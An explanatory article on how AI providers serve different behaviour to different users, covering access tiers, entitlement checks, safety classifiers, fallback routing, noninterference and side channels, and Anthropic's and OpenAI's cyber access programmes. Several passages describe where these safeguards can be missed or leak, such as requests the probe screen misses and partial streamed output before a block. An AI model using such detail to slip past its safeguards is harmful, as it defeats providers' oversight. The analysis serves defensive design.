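# Serving different AI behaviour to different users, and how privileged behaviour leaks

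## How one system gives different users different behaviour

Artificial intelligence (AI) providers often make what looks like a single product behave differently for different users. Most of these products use a large language model, a program that has learned from large amounts of text and writes its answer one fragment (a "token") at a time. People reach the model over the internet, either in a chat application or through an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests. Because the model runs on the provider's machines, the provider can handle each request according to who sent it. A verified security tester, a fourteen-year-old, an employee of a corporate customer and a stranger with an API key can send the same sentence and get four different replies.

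An access tier is a level of permission that determines which models, safeguards, data and tools a user gets. Providers and their customers base these permissions on the user's role, such as employee, administrator or verified tester. A privileged path is any route through the system to behaviour or information reserved for some users.

### Why providers release selectively

Toby Shevlane named and made the case for structured access in *Structured access* (2022). Under this arrangement, a developer keeps control of an AI system and lets people interact with it at arm's length, to keep dangerous capabilities out of general circulation while leaving harmless ones available. Shevlane distinguishes use controls, which govern who may use the system and for what, from modification controls, which stop users from getting round the use controls by altering the system or taking it apart. Someone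 who has a model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine its behaviour) on a private computer can retrain it to stop refusing requests, so his argument favours cloud services over downloads. One of his examples is GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI put behind an API in 2020 instead of publishing. Hosting a model also lets the developer allow some types of user to do more than others.

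Shevlane also discusses the objection that this arrangement concentrates power in whoever controls access. Axios had reported an example by June 2026, in *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers*. Organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, for access to its restricted Mythos Preview, according to the article. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with protections against some cybersecurity and biology requests. It had offered Mythos 5, the stronger-access version, to users already in the restricted programme.

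Security work is the clearest example of why a provider would want to give different users different behaviour. Defenders routinely search software for vulnerabilities, take malware apart and test networks by attacking them, but attackers can use the same techniques, which OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes as "inherently dual-use". A provider that wants to help defenders without equipping attackers therefore can't give everyone the same access. Axios noted that selective access also lets both companies sell their most capable models while keeping them from the general public.

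Age works differently, because most people never apply for the adult tier. In *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), OpenAI announced a system that estimates whether a consumer account belongs to someone under 18 and sets the safeguards accordingly. According to OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, a revised estimate may move an account from the adult experience to the teenage one, and a user who then proves to be an adult gets the adult experience back. Treatment also depends on what the user pays. OpenAI's *Strong Teen Safety Protections* allows advertisements to be shown to adults on the free tier or the cheap Go subscription, but not to teenagers on any tier.

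Confidentiality is another reason to give users different behaviour. A company that gives its staff an assistant with access to contracts and salary files does not want the same assistant to quote them to customers. Providers also protect their own material. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists the categories of request that its safeguards decline, including help with developing competing AI models and attempts to make a model reproduce its internal reasoning. Anthropic's commercial terms also restrict developing competing models, so that safeguard at least partly serves its business.

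### One request, step by step

Suppose a user submits network software and asks for its security flaws and a demonstration of how an attacker would exploit one. The steps below follow a common order, but real systems merge some of them, and a later step can send the request back to an earlier one.

The server begins with authentication. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder define this as verifying the identity of whoever makes a request, and distinguish it from authorisation, the granting of access. In a chat application, the user logs in. For API traffic, Anthropic requires a secret key in the header of every request and ties each key to one workspace, a subdivision of the customer's account. The key identifies the account and workspace but not the person using it, and anyone who copies it gets the same access.

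The system next looks up the entitlement, which is the provider's stored record that a given account, project or workspace may use a given tier. An entitlement can have several layers, as in Daybreak, OpenAI's programme for vetted cybersecurity users. Under OpenAI's rules in late November 2026, an organisation that wanted fewer refusals from the model GPT-6.2 Astra needed approval for the higher tier, Daybreak Red. An owner then had to enable the tier for the right project or users, and the individual request had to switch it on. If any of these is missing, the tester in the example gets the same safeguards as the public. For the specialised model GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI also checks that an API request comes from an approved network address. An enforcement point is the component that makes such a check and can refuse the request.

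The server then selects the model that will answer. The request names a model, sometimes by an alias that the server translates into a specific model. For example, Anthropic's older alias "claude-sonnet-4-5" points to the most recent dated version of that model, whereas Anthropic promises in *Model IDs and versioning* that each newer name will stay with one fixed set of weights. The name alone does not determine behaviour, because Anthropic says the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around a model can change while the weights do not. Users may get different models at this step, or the same model with different safeguards. In Daybreak, the model and the safeguards are separate settings, and selecting the higher tier does not switch the user to another model. A provider can also load an adapter, a small set of added weights that changes the model's behaviour for one user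 only.

Before the model runs, the server assembles its input. It puts the user's text last or nearly last, after a system prompt containing instructions from the provider or the application, which the user normally does not see. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company's own apps put such a prompt at the start of every conversation and that updates to it do not apply to the API, so a subscriber in the app and a programmer using the same model start from different instructions. Anthropic publishes one version of its core prompt but uses that version in only some chats. The server may also add search results and descriptions of tools such as a mail client or a database. An employee's request can bring in files that a customer's request cannot. OpenAI lets adults in the United States connect medical records and applies separate model instructions to teenagers.

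An input classifier then examines the result, though some systems run it earlier. A safeguard classifier is a separate model that scores requests or answers and triggers a block or a change of model. For the code in the example, the likely flag is "cyber", a category that Anthropic admits can also catch benign security work. DeepLearning.AI reported in *Claude's Benchmark Problems* that when Fable 5 came out, a flagged prompt never reached the model. Anthropic's apps sent it to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 instead, which is called fallback. The API refused the request unless the developer had enabled fallback. Mythos 5 runs without these classifiers, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, so a user entitled to it skips this step.

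If the request gets through, the model responds, but it may still decline to help. Its developer has trained it to refuse certain requests, and the system prompt may add others. OpenAI tells Daybreak users to distinguish these model-level refusals from system-level measures, which block, slow or reroute a request before completion. The two can be hard for users to tell apart.

An output classifier checks the answer, sometimes while the model is still writing it, so what a user sees can depend on how the answer is delivered. On Anthropic's API, a user who receives the answer as a live stream may already have read part of it when the classifier intervenes. If the developer has set a fallback model, that model continues from the text so far. A user who waits for the complete answer never sees the text written before the classifier intervened.

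Last, the server logs the exchange. Anyone who wanted Fable 5 had to let Anthropic keep prompts and outputs for 30 days. OpenAI treats the option of retaining no data as separate from Daybreak approval. Records can also change later behaviour. After a fallback, Anthropic records which model served the conversation and keeps that record for about an hour. It sends later turns straight to that model if they also allow a fallback. In early 2026 OpenAI was applying some of its cyber checks to whole accounts, so a user's treatment could depend on what else the account had done. OpenAI planned to judge most requests individually later.

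### Getting in, and finding out

A system of this kind can fail when an outsider uses a privileged path to get answers from the restricted model, perhaps with a stolen key or through a server that doesn't check permissions. It can also fail when an outsider learns what the path contains without using it. For example, the text of a hidden prompt may appear in an ordinary answer, or a slightly slower response may reveal that a certain document exists.

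The failures call for different defences. In Daybreak, for example, some models may be missing from the API's list of available models, but OpenAI tells approved customers to call them by name anyway and warns that selecting a model does not grant access. Leaving a model off the list hides it, but the entitlement check has to stop unapproved callers who know the name. Even a flawless entitlement check cannot protect a secret that the provider has put into everybody's system prompt. One failure can also lead to another, as when a leaked document contains a working password.

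Saltzer and Schroeder set out two principles that apply directly to the request path and help guard against invocation. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check authority for every access to every protected object. In an AI service, the protected objects include the models, documents, tools, stored conversations and fallback routes, and the check has to happen whichever interface the request came through. Saltzer and Schroeder were wary of systems that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because the permission may have changed since. OpenAI, for example, says that changes to a project's Daybreak access can take up to 15 minutes to spread. If withdrawals take as long as grants, a user may keep access for up to 15 minutes after it is withdrawn. In *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* (2012), Richard Smith counted complete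 mediation among the principles that had "failed to thrive" in practice, unlike least privilege, the rule that a program gets only the permissions it needs.

Under default denial, which Saltzer and Schroeder call fail-safe defaults, a system refuses a request unless it finds a permission. The alternative is to allow a request unless the system finds a prohibition. Saltzer and Schroeder favour default denial because a wrongly refused user complains and somebody repairs the fault, while a wrongly admitted user has no reason to report it. Daybreak follows this principle. It is off by default, and a request to the model GPT-6.1 Terra that omits the setting gets standard safeguards. The age system also follows it, at least as OpenAI described it in *Building towards age prediction*, because an account of uncertain age gets the under-18 experience. A safeguard classifier usually does the opposite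 and allows whatever it does not flag, so the users it wrongly allows have no reason to report the error.

### Noninterference

Access checks control who can use privileged behaviour, but they do not address outsiders who only learn about it. The concept of noninterference is useful for this problem. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer, 1982) introduced it for computers with several users. The paper models a system as a machine that changes state with each command and shows each user some output. One group of users does not interfere with another if removing all of the first group's commands from any command history leaves unchanged the output that each member of the second group sees afterwards. In the paper's example, the commands create, write, modify or delete a file. If those commands do not interfere with a certain user, and the file did not exist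 at the start, the system must always report to that user that the file does not exist, whatever anyone else has done to it.

This is a condition on pairs of histories. The message "no such file" leaks information only if the system would have sent a different message if the facts had been different. *Mathematical Models of Computer Security*, a tutorial chapter, states that outlawing certain behaviours cannot, in general, capture security properties. A filter that inspects answers one at a time has the same limitation.

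Goguen and Meseguer's machine is deterministic, and a language model usually is not: it draws its tokens at random, so two identical requests may get different answers even when nothing hidden has changed. The condition therefore has to compare probabilities. Let s stand for the privileged contents of the system, such as a restricted document, a hidden prompt or an adapter. Let x be a request from an unprivileged user, and P(s, x) the probability distribution of everything that this user observes after sending x. Noninterference then requires, for every x and for any two possible contents s and s',

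P(s, x) = P(s', x).

Noninterference applies to everything a user can observe, including details that accompany the answer. An answer from Anthropic comes with the name of the model that wrote it and a token count for each attempt. When a classifier declines a streamed request before any output and a fallback model takes over, the wait for the first piece of the answer includes the time spent on the declined attempt, and for some categories the refusal appears on the bill. These details break noninterference if the secret influences them, but not if they depend only on the request and on rules that are the same whatever the secret is. An unintended signal that reveals hidden information, such as a response time, is called a side channel. Goguen and Meseguer assume that their output function captures all the information the system gives to users, and they set aside both user authentication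 and statistical inference from permitted information. Their model therefore treats a thief with a valid key as a privileged user.

Exact equality is a strict requirement, and one can relax it by allowing a small difference. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any one event. If the distance between the answer distributions under s and s' is at most e for every x, s and s', and a fair coin toss decides which of the two the system holds, an observer who sees one answer can guess correctly with probability at most 1/2 + e/2. With e = 0.01, that is 50.5%.

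An observer can learn more about the secret by asking repeatedly. Suppose the observer makes n queries, and the answers are independent once the secret is fixed. Start with all n answers coming from a system holding s, and replace them one by one with answers from a system holding s'. Each replacement changes one answer, so it moves the joint distribution by at most e. By the triangle inequality, the total distance after n replacements is at most the sum of these steps, which is at most ne. The same bound holds if the observer chooses each query based on earlier answers, or if the server keeps records between queries, provided that the distributions of each new answer under s and s' are within e of each other whatever came before.

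With e = 0.01 and n = 100, the bound is 1. Total variation distance can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing after 100 queries.

The observer may still not know the secret by then. For independent answers, a sharper calculation gives a maximum distance of 1 - (1 - e)^n, which is about 0.63 for these figures. A system reaches this maximum if it produces some telltale phrase in one answer out of a hundred while holding s, and never while holding s'. When the system holds s, an observer has a 63% chance of seeing the phrase at least once in 100 queries, and a more than 99% chance in 500. A faint general bias reveals much less. If the secret only moves the chance of a one-word "yes" from 50% to 51%, the distance for a single answer is again 0.01, but after 100 answers it is only about 0.08.

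A provider rarely knows in advance which kind of difference it has, so it has to plan for the worse one. To keep the linear bound at 0.01 over a million queries, e must be no more than one in a hundred million, which is far too small to confirm by reading sample answers. The provider can get e = 0 by design if it computes everything the unprivileged user observes without using the secret.

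## Who gets which tier at the AI laboratories

Goguen and Meseguer's condition applies once users are divided into groups. At the AI laboratories, staff do much of this sorting when they review applications. The published rules are most detailed for cybersecurity.

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, from the general public and at first gave access only to a short list of large partner organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic explained the decision by citing software flaws the model had found. These included a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a widely used program for encoding video, in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. The model had also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the software on most of the world's servers, to turn an ordinary user's access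 into complete control of the machine.

Nearly 50 partners took part at the launch, including Apple, Amazon and Microsoft, according to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*. Anthropic later invited about 150 more, including power, water and telecom companies. It looked for organisations where an attack would do the most damage. For most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that the company wanted to give these defenders time to find and fix flaws before models of similar ability reached the public or attackers.

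A separate scheme, the original Cyber Verification Program, let vetted security teams use Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models with reduced safeguards. Anthropic combined the two schemes on 6 October 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams*.

### Anthropic's three tiers

The combined programme is still called the Cyber Verification Program. Every tier includes recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models, and the tier determines how far Anthropic relaxes the cyber safeguards on them.

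Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes Defense Access as the tier for incident response, malware analysis and checking whether suspected vulnerabilities are real. Organisations can apply, as can individuals such as independent researchers, open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters. Red Team Access adds the development of exploits and other offensive tools, as well as authorised penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. Only organisations can apply, and each may give access to at most 75 people. Specialized Access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, flight operating systems and interbank transfer infrastructure, and is limited to 25 people per organisation. Running a power grid does not by itself qualify a company for this tier, and Anthropic expects Defense Access to suit most operators of critical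 infrastructure.

Anthropic asks for more evidence for each higher tier. An individual needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number. Both describe their security work, and an organisation also attests to certain security controls, which are stricter in higher tiers.

To get Red Team Access, a company's in-house team must show that the company runs a security programme, with evidence such as an ISO/IEC 27001 certificate (an international standard for managing information security) or a paid bug bounty that has run for at least 12 months. The team must also name its leader, confirm that somebody with authority over the target approves each test in advance, and provide professional certifications, public work or a redacted test report. A penetration testing firm needs only one credential in its own name,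 such as full membership of the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams or a recent credit in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A smaller firm without such a credential needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent document from its client work. Applicants for Specialized Access must list what they cannot do with Red Team Access and show that they are authorised to test the systems in question.

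Every tier prohibits mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage, extortion, election interference, and any request with stated malicious intent. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports that under Red Team Access, real-time blocks still apply to actions such as deploying ransomware or testing high-risk safety systems. The programme doesn't change safeguards outside cybersecurity, so an approved penetration tester who asks about dangerous biology gets the same treatment as anyone else.

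Approval covers work on the organisation's own systems. A security firm that wants to use Claude for its clients needs a second approval. This is usually for a managed service, in which the firm's staff operate the model and the client receives only the finished work.

Anthropic has changed several of these rules since the October launch. In an October edition of its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), it promised an answer within seven business days and said it would place each applicant in the highest tier that the applicant's evidence supported. It was not yet reviewing applications for products that customers would use themselves. Its later rules set a target of two days for Defense Access and two weeks for Red Team Access, where high demand has slowed reviews. Anthropic now accepts applications for defensive products whose users can neither direct the model nor see its raw output, and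 it has added the newer Mythos 5.2 to all three tiers.

### What Anthropic's own test shows

Anthropic tested the tiers by running Claude Opus 5.5 on CyScenarioBench, a benchmark that measures whether a model can plan and carry out multi-stage cyber operations. For each tier, the model attempted each of the 10 challenges five times, for a total of 50 trials, with that tier's safeguards in place.

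Help Net Security reported the results. Without access to the programme, the safeguards blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, the safeguards blocked 46 trials at some point, and the other four succeeded. Under Red Team Access, they blocked none, and the model completed 34 of the 50. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) compares that 68% success rate with 67.6% for the model with no safeguards, which the article takes to represent Specialized Access. Each trial out of 50 is worth two percentage points, so the 67.6% must come from a different number of trials or another way of scoring.

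The test is good evidence that the settings take effect. The same model went from no successes to 34 when only the safeguards changed, a gap far too large for chance. The individual rates are less certain. If the trials were independent, 34 successes in 50 would be compatible with a true success rate of about 54% to 79%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because five attempts at one challenge tend to succeed or fail together. The safeguards may also fail occasionally, even though they blocked all 50 trials. If each trial had a 6% chance of getting past the first prompt, all 50 would still be blocked about one time in twenty.

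A provider that runs its own test also chooses the tasks. These were attack scenarios, so the results don't show how often the safeguards block legitimate work, the error that most bothers defenders. Anthropic warns that this still happens in its tiers. The challenges were also fixed in advance, whereas a determined attacker with an ordinary account would adapt to each refusal. An outside team would have to attack the public safeguards this way before anyone could say how well they work.

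According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic says the results make it confident it can safely share advanced cyber skills with more defenders. For Red Team Access, the results suggest the safeguards barely hinder operations of this kind. Safety in that tier therefore depends on choosing the right people, protecting their accounts and monitoring what they do, none of which the benchmark tested.

### OpenAI's Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red

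OpenAI calls its programme Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) describes the two tiers introduced in August 2026. Daybreak Blue reduces refusals on some general-purpose models for defensive work. Daybreak Red reduces them on more models and adds models that OpenAI has trained specifically for cybersecurity.

Customers approved for Blue need separate approval for Red, and Red customers need another approval for GPT-6 Cyber, the most capable of the specialised models. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected Red customers on 5 November 2026 and opened the earlier GPT-5.6 Cyber to all Red customers the same day, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI rates GPT-6 Cyber "Critical" for cybersecurity under its own safety framework and GPT-5.6 Cyber "High". The company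 said it would extend GPT-6 Cyber to all Red customers over the following weeks, but its rules in late November still required separate approval.

Adults can apply for Blue as individuals if they have a paid plan, verify their identity and use a physical security key. Red is open only to businesses and a few individuals granted exceptions. According to OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company submits an intake form, the verification firm Persona checks the business, and OpenAI then reviews its eligibility and suitability. OpenAI publishes less detail than Anthropic about what evidence is enough. One factor, the applicant's ability to strengthen "the broader cybersecurity ecosystem", leaves plenty of room for judgement.

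The effect of an approval depends on the model. OpenAI gave these combinations in late November 2026:

| Model | No Daybreak access | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6.2 Sol, Astra, GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Reduced refusals |
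| GPT-5.5-Cyber | No access | No access | Existing customers only |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Reduced refusals, with separate approval |

A Blue customer who moves from GPT-6 Sol to the newer GPT-6.1 Sol goes back to standard safeguards. OpenAI says it is working to reduce refusals for Blue customers on Astra.

Developers choose a tier for each API request by setting `access_programs.cyber` to `standard`, `daybreak_blue` or `daybreak_red`. An organisation with Red approval should still choose Blue for GPT-6 Sol, but both Cyber models in OpenAI's Responses API require Red.

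Standard safeguards became the default with GPT-6.1 Terra. With earlier models, a request that omits the setting uses the highest Daybreak tier available to the project. The new default is closer to least privilege, because under the older one even routine requests from an enabled project run with reduced safeguards.

The behaviour an approved tester gets also depends on the interface. Terra's reduced refusals are available through the Responses API, but requests through Chat Completions, another OpenAI interface, always get standard safeguards. In the Codex coding app, the user has to switch Daybreak on. The same tester can therefore get an answer in one interface and a refusal in another, even when everything is working correctly.

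The model behind an alias can change and depends on the customer's approved access, according to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*. OpenAI's *Daybreak Blue* lists `gpt-daybreak-blue-latest` as an alias for GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI's *Daybreak Red* lists a similar alias for GPT-5.6 Cyber. Two Red customers could therefore send the same alias and reach different models if only one of them has approval for GPT-6 Cyber. The server has to check permission for the model it finally selects, because permission to use the alias isn't enough.

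OpenAI has published results from an internal test it ran in August. The requests were about advanced attacks, including developing exploit chains, bypassing authentication and gaining higher privileges on a system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with standard safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. Of the specialised models in Red, the older GPT-5.5-Cyber completed 57.3% and GPT-5.6 Cyber completed 95.0%. Only GPT-5.6 Cyber helped with one example request, which was for a tool to bypass the password prompts on a Mac and decrypt browser cookies.

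Blue access removes the system-level guardrails around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the result rose only from 1.5% to 2.0% because the model's training still led it to refuse nearly everything in the test. OpenAI trained another model to get past these refusals. The test is a poor measure of how useful Blue is, because OpenAI filled it with the kind of request Red is meant for rather than malware analysis and incident response, which are a Blue customer's everyday work.

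The test also measures how often a model responds, not how good its answers are, so the 95% can't be compared with the 68% that Claude Opus 5.5 achieved with Red Team Access, which was a rate of finished operations. In OpenAI's separate tests of skill, GPT-5.6 Cyber beat GPT-5.6 Sol on one benchmark of exploit development, but Sol with Blue access did best on a harder one under its standard limit of 300 turns. Sol also did better on a test of finding and reporting vulnerabilities, which OpenAI attributes to the Cyber model sometimes writing shorter reports.

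### Access decided by governments

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its top tier, together with the US government. Existing Glasswing members moved into the tier and kept the models they already used without a new approval.

Nationality and government clearance had already affected access earlier in 2026. Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were suspended in June over foreign nationals, and GPT-5.6 Sol was released to cleared customers. Access to these models later widened. By 21 August, customers on Anthropic's Enterprise plans could scan their code with Mythos 5, and OpenAI now lists Sol among the models that customers can use with standard safeguards and without Daybreak approval.

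Rules of this kind are hard to enforce through an ordinary API. An API key does not show the citizenship of the person using it. A provider that must exclude foreign nationals has to verify every user, rely on its customers to do so, or withdraw the model from people who may be eligible. A rule about cleared organisations is easier to apply because the provider can attach the clearance to the account, but the organisation still has to control who uses the account.

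Anthropic also makes political and legal judgements, so an applicant's country and customers can count against it even if its security work is excellent. In its October rules, Anthropic said that it considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could force the applicant to hand over access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, though government red teams can apply for Red Team Access.

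The White House considered another way to help defenders. According to Engadget, President Trump was expected to sign an order letting the federal government share vulnerabilities found by AI with critical institutions before the models became public. The signing was reportedly postponed after Trump and the technology industry objected. Such an order could have let a hospital or water company receive warnings without qualifying for access to the model.

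### Age as a role

ChatGPT's age system assigns users a role without an application. Daybreak also requires individuals to be at least 18, but applicants go through an identity check before getting any access.

Estimating users' ages saves most adults from having to show identification, but it mistakes some adults for teenagers and some teenagers for adults. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 accounts belong to teenagers, and that the system recognises 90 of them but also mistakes 5% of the 900 adults for teenagers. The teenage tier would then contain 90 teenagers and 45 adults, so a third of its users would be there by mistake. The other ten teenagers would be in the adult tier.

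A more cautious setting would catch some of those ten teenagers but treat more adults as under 18. OpenAI accepts that tradeoff by treating uncertain accounts as under 18. Misclassified adults can at least prove their age, while the teenagers have little reason to report the error.

### Broad access or a small group

Many defenders have been getting high refusal rates from the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). These refusals are the practical argument for verifying many people. Attackers need no approval if they download a model's weights and remove its guardrails. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) cites a TechCrunch report that some security researchers feel the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against such attackers.

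The strength of this argument depends on how close downloadable models are to the best models. Restricting the best models denies attackers something valuable if downloadable models are well behind, but mostly hinders people who follow the rules if they are close. Anthropic, which began with the smaller group, has said that cheap, fast models with powerful cyber capabilities are "around the corner", so on its own view the benefit of a small group is temporary.

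Glasswing shows how much a limited group can do in that time. Its partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. Anthropic's scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of these combined findings have been rated critical or high severity so far. The total is rough because the partners' figures come from a survey of only some partners, who sorted their findings in different ways. It also counts flaws found rather than fixed, and users aren't protected from a flaw until someone fixes it. Supporters of either side can cite the total, because a small group achieved a great deal but there was evidently far more to find than a small group could deal with.

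The argument for keeping the group small is that each added organisation is another that could lose control of its access. Suppose each approved organisation has an independent one in a thousand chance of doing so each year. The chance of at least one loss in a year is then about 5% with 50 organisations, 18% with 200, and more than 99% with 5,000. These figures are only illustrative, but they show why a large programme cannot rely on vetting alone. It has to assume that some approved accounts will be stolen or misused, and be ready to notice and cut them off. Unauthorised use can also happen in a small programme, as it did with Mythos Preview.

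Anthropic has tried to avoid the choice by giving customers the model's results without direct access to the model. In August, it argued that direct access poses the greatest risk because it lets a malicious user steer the model. Customers of its Claude Security product can have Mythos 5 scan code they own and receive a list of findings with suggested fixes, but they cannot ask the model to write an exploit. Anthropic is also working with security companies that will run Mythos behind their own tools.

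This is the most promising compromise for an organisation that mainly needs to patch its software. It is much less useful to a researcher investigating an unfamiliar kind of flaw, who has to ask follow-up questions that nobody planned for. A list of unpatched weaknesses is also valuable to an attacker, so customers must not be able to get around the restriction to code they own.

In its June article on the "kingmakers" of cybersecurity, Axios described selective access as a new centre of power in an industry where a company's advantage had previously come from talent, data and infrastructure. OpenAI allows companies including Accenture, IBM, CrowdStrike, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks to build its cyber models into their products and services. Ordinary Daybreak customers may use the models only for internal work, so a small competitor without such an agreement cannot offer them to its clients.

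The laboratories can reply that somebody has to choose as long as unrestricted release is dangerous, and that their criteria have become more open. Glasswing began with fewer than 50 partners, but a bug hunter with no employer can now get Defense Access to a Mythos model. Anthropic asks small testing firms for ordinary business documents and two certified testers. Both companies are also funding access for those who could not otherwise afford it. Anthropic has a $35 million fund of credits for securing open-source software, and OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise government agencies and providers of essential services with limited resources, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*.

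These replies are convincing for the lower tiers but less convincing at the top. An applicant for Defense Access can read what to submit and expect an answer in days. Specialized Access has no target date, and the US government takes part in the review, whose standards are mostly unpublished. The government answers to voters, but only in one country, and the software at risk is used everywhere.

The published criteria also don't provide for an independent appeal. Applicants whom Anthropic rejects may reapply after seven days, but Anthropic again makes the decision. It also reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies. OpenAI tells customers who believe it has wrongly limited their access to contact its support team.

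## Classifiers that change the model or block the answer

Most people never apply to a programme like Daybreak or Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic still gives them the same underlying model as its vetted customers, but uses classifiers to restrict what it can do. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes the two products as configurations of one model with the same weights. Fable 5, which went on general release on 9 June 2026, differs from Mythos 5 only in its safeguards.

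Mythos 5's safeguards vary by user group. At launch, Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners a version without the cyber safeguards. It planned another for biology researchers, without the biology and chemistry safeguards but with the cyber ones. A provider can make several products this way from one set of weights, and change what each one allows without retraining the model. The drawback is that Fable 5 has all of Mythos 5's capabilities, so if the classifiers miss a request, the full model answers it unless its training leads it to refuse.

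### What the classifiers flag

Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, the development of frontier AI models, and distillation, which means collecting a model's answers in bulk to train a competing model.

The cyber safeguard works in two stages. First, a small detector called a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. The probe passes anything suspicious to a separate language model that Anthropic trained as a classifier, and the system combines the two verdicts to determine whether to block the conversation. Running the larger classifier on only a fraction of the traffic saves computing, but a request that the probe misses never reaches the classifier. Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of prohibited cyber exchanges and on attacks generated by automated testers. It gave extra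 weight to long tasks that the model carries out on its own, which it regards as the route to widespread abuse.

The safeguard targets a type of work, whatever the user's intent. Anthropic designed it to catch dual-use activities too, so it may be working as intended when it flags an honest penetration tester, even if the tester considers the flag a mistake. When Anthropic promises fewer false positives, it means fewer flags on work it never intended to block, such as fixing a known flaw.

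The restrictions were even broader in biology. Anthropic's earlier classifiers blocked a narrow range of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, the company diverted most requests about biology and chemistry because it was no longer certain that blocking the narrow range was enough. One reason was a test involving adeno-associated viruses, which are used to carry gene therapies into cells. Mythos-class models predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell better than specialised protein models, without being trained for the task. The same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

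Anthropic made a finer distinction in cybersecurity with Fable 5.1, released on 1 September 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) explains that the model may search source code for vulnerabilities but not compiled binaries, the machine-readable files that software companies ship to customers. Defenders usually have their own software's source code and attackers often don't, so the file type is a rough guide to the user's role. It is less reliable for open-source software, which attackers can download too. The rule also hinders malware analysts, who are defenders but usually have only the binary.

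### What happens after a flag

Anthropic's apps tell the user whenever a flagged request has fallen back to Claude Opus 4.8, while the API by default refuses the request and returns a machine-readable category. The different defaults make sense because someone in a chat usually wants an answer from some model, whereas a program that measures or depends on Fable 5 could go wrong if another model supplied part of its results.

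Some of Anthropic's own benchmark scores for Fable 5 mix the work of two models. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 practical coding tasks, Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%. In 20.9% of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard handed the rest of the task to Opus 4.8. If Fable 5 matched Mythos 5 in the other trials, the flagged trials scored about 18 percentage points below what Mythos 5 would have achieved on them. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software repairs, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were only 0.3 points apart. The safeguards' effect on performance therefore depends heavily on the kind of programming.

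On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts. The flag came after an average of 27 turns out of a possible 300, so the stronger model can work on a task for a while before the handover. It may not achieve much in that time. In Anthropic's launch tests, where the safeguards blocked requests instead of passing them to a fallback model, Fable 5 made no progress on offensive cyber tasks. The tests did not include attempts to evade the safeguards, which Anthropic considers extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

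Ordinary users see fallback less often. Anthropic put the rate at under 5% of sessions at launch. In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*, Dianne Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, said the company was being "deliberately more conservative" at first and that she expected fallbacks on harmless requests to decline.

The decline was uneven. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reported that Fable 5 returned from its suspension on 1 July with further restrictions in response to US government concerns. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced a change that had cut biology fallbacks by about 85% in the company's testing. Anthropic expected far fewer fallbacks on everyday questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork.

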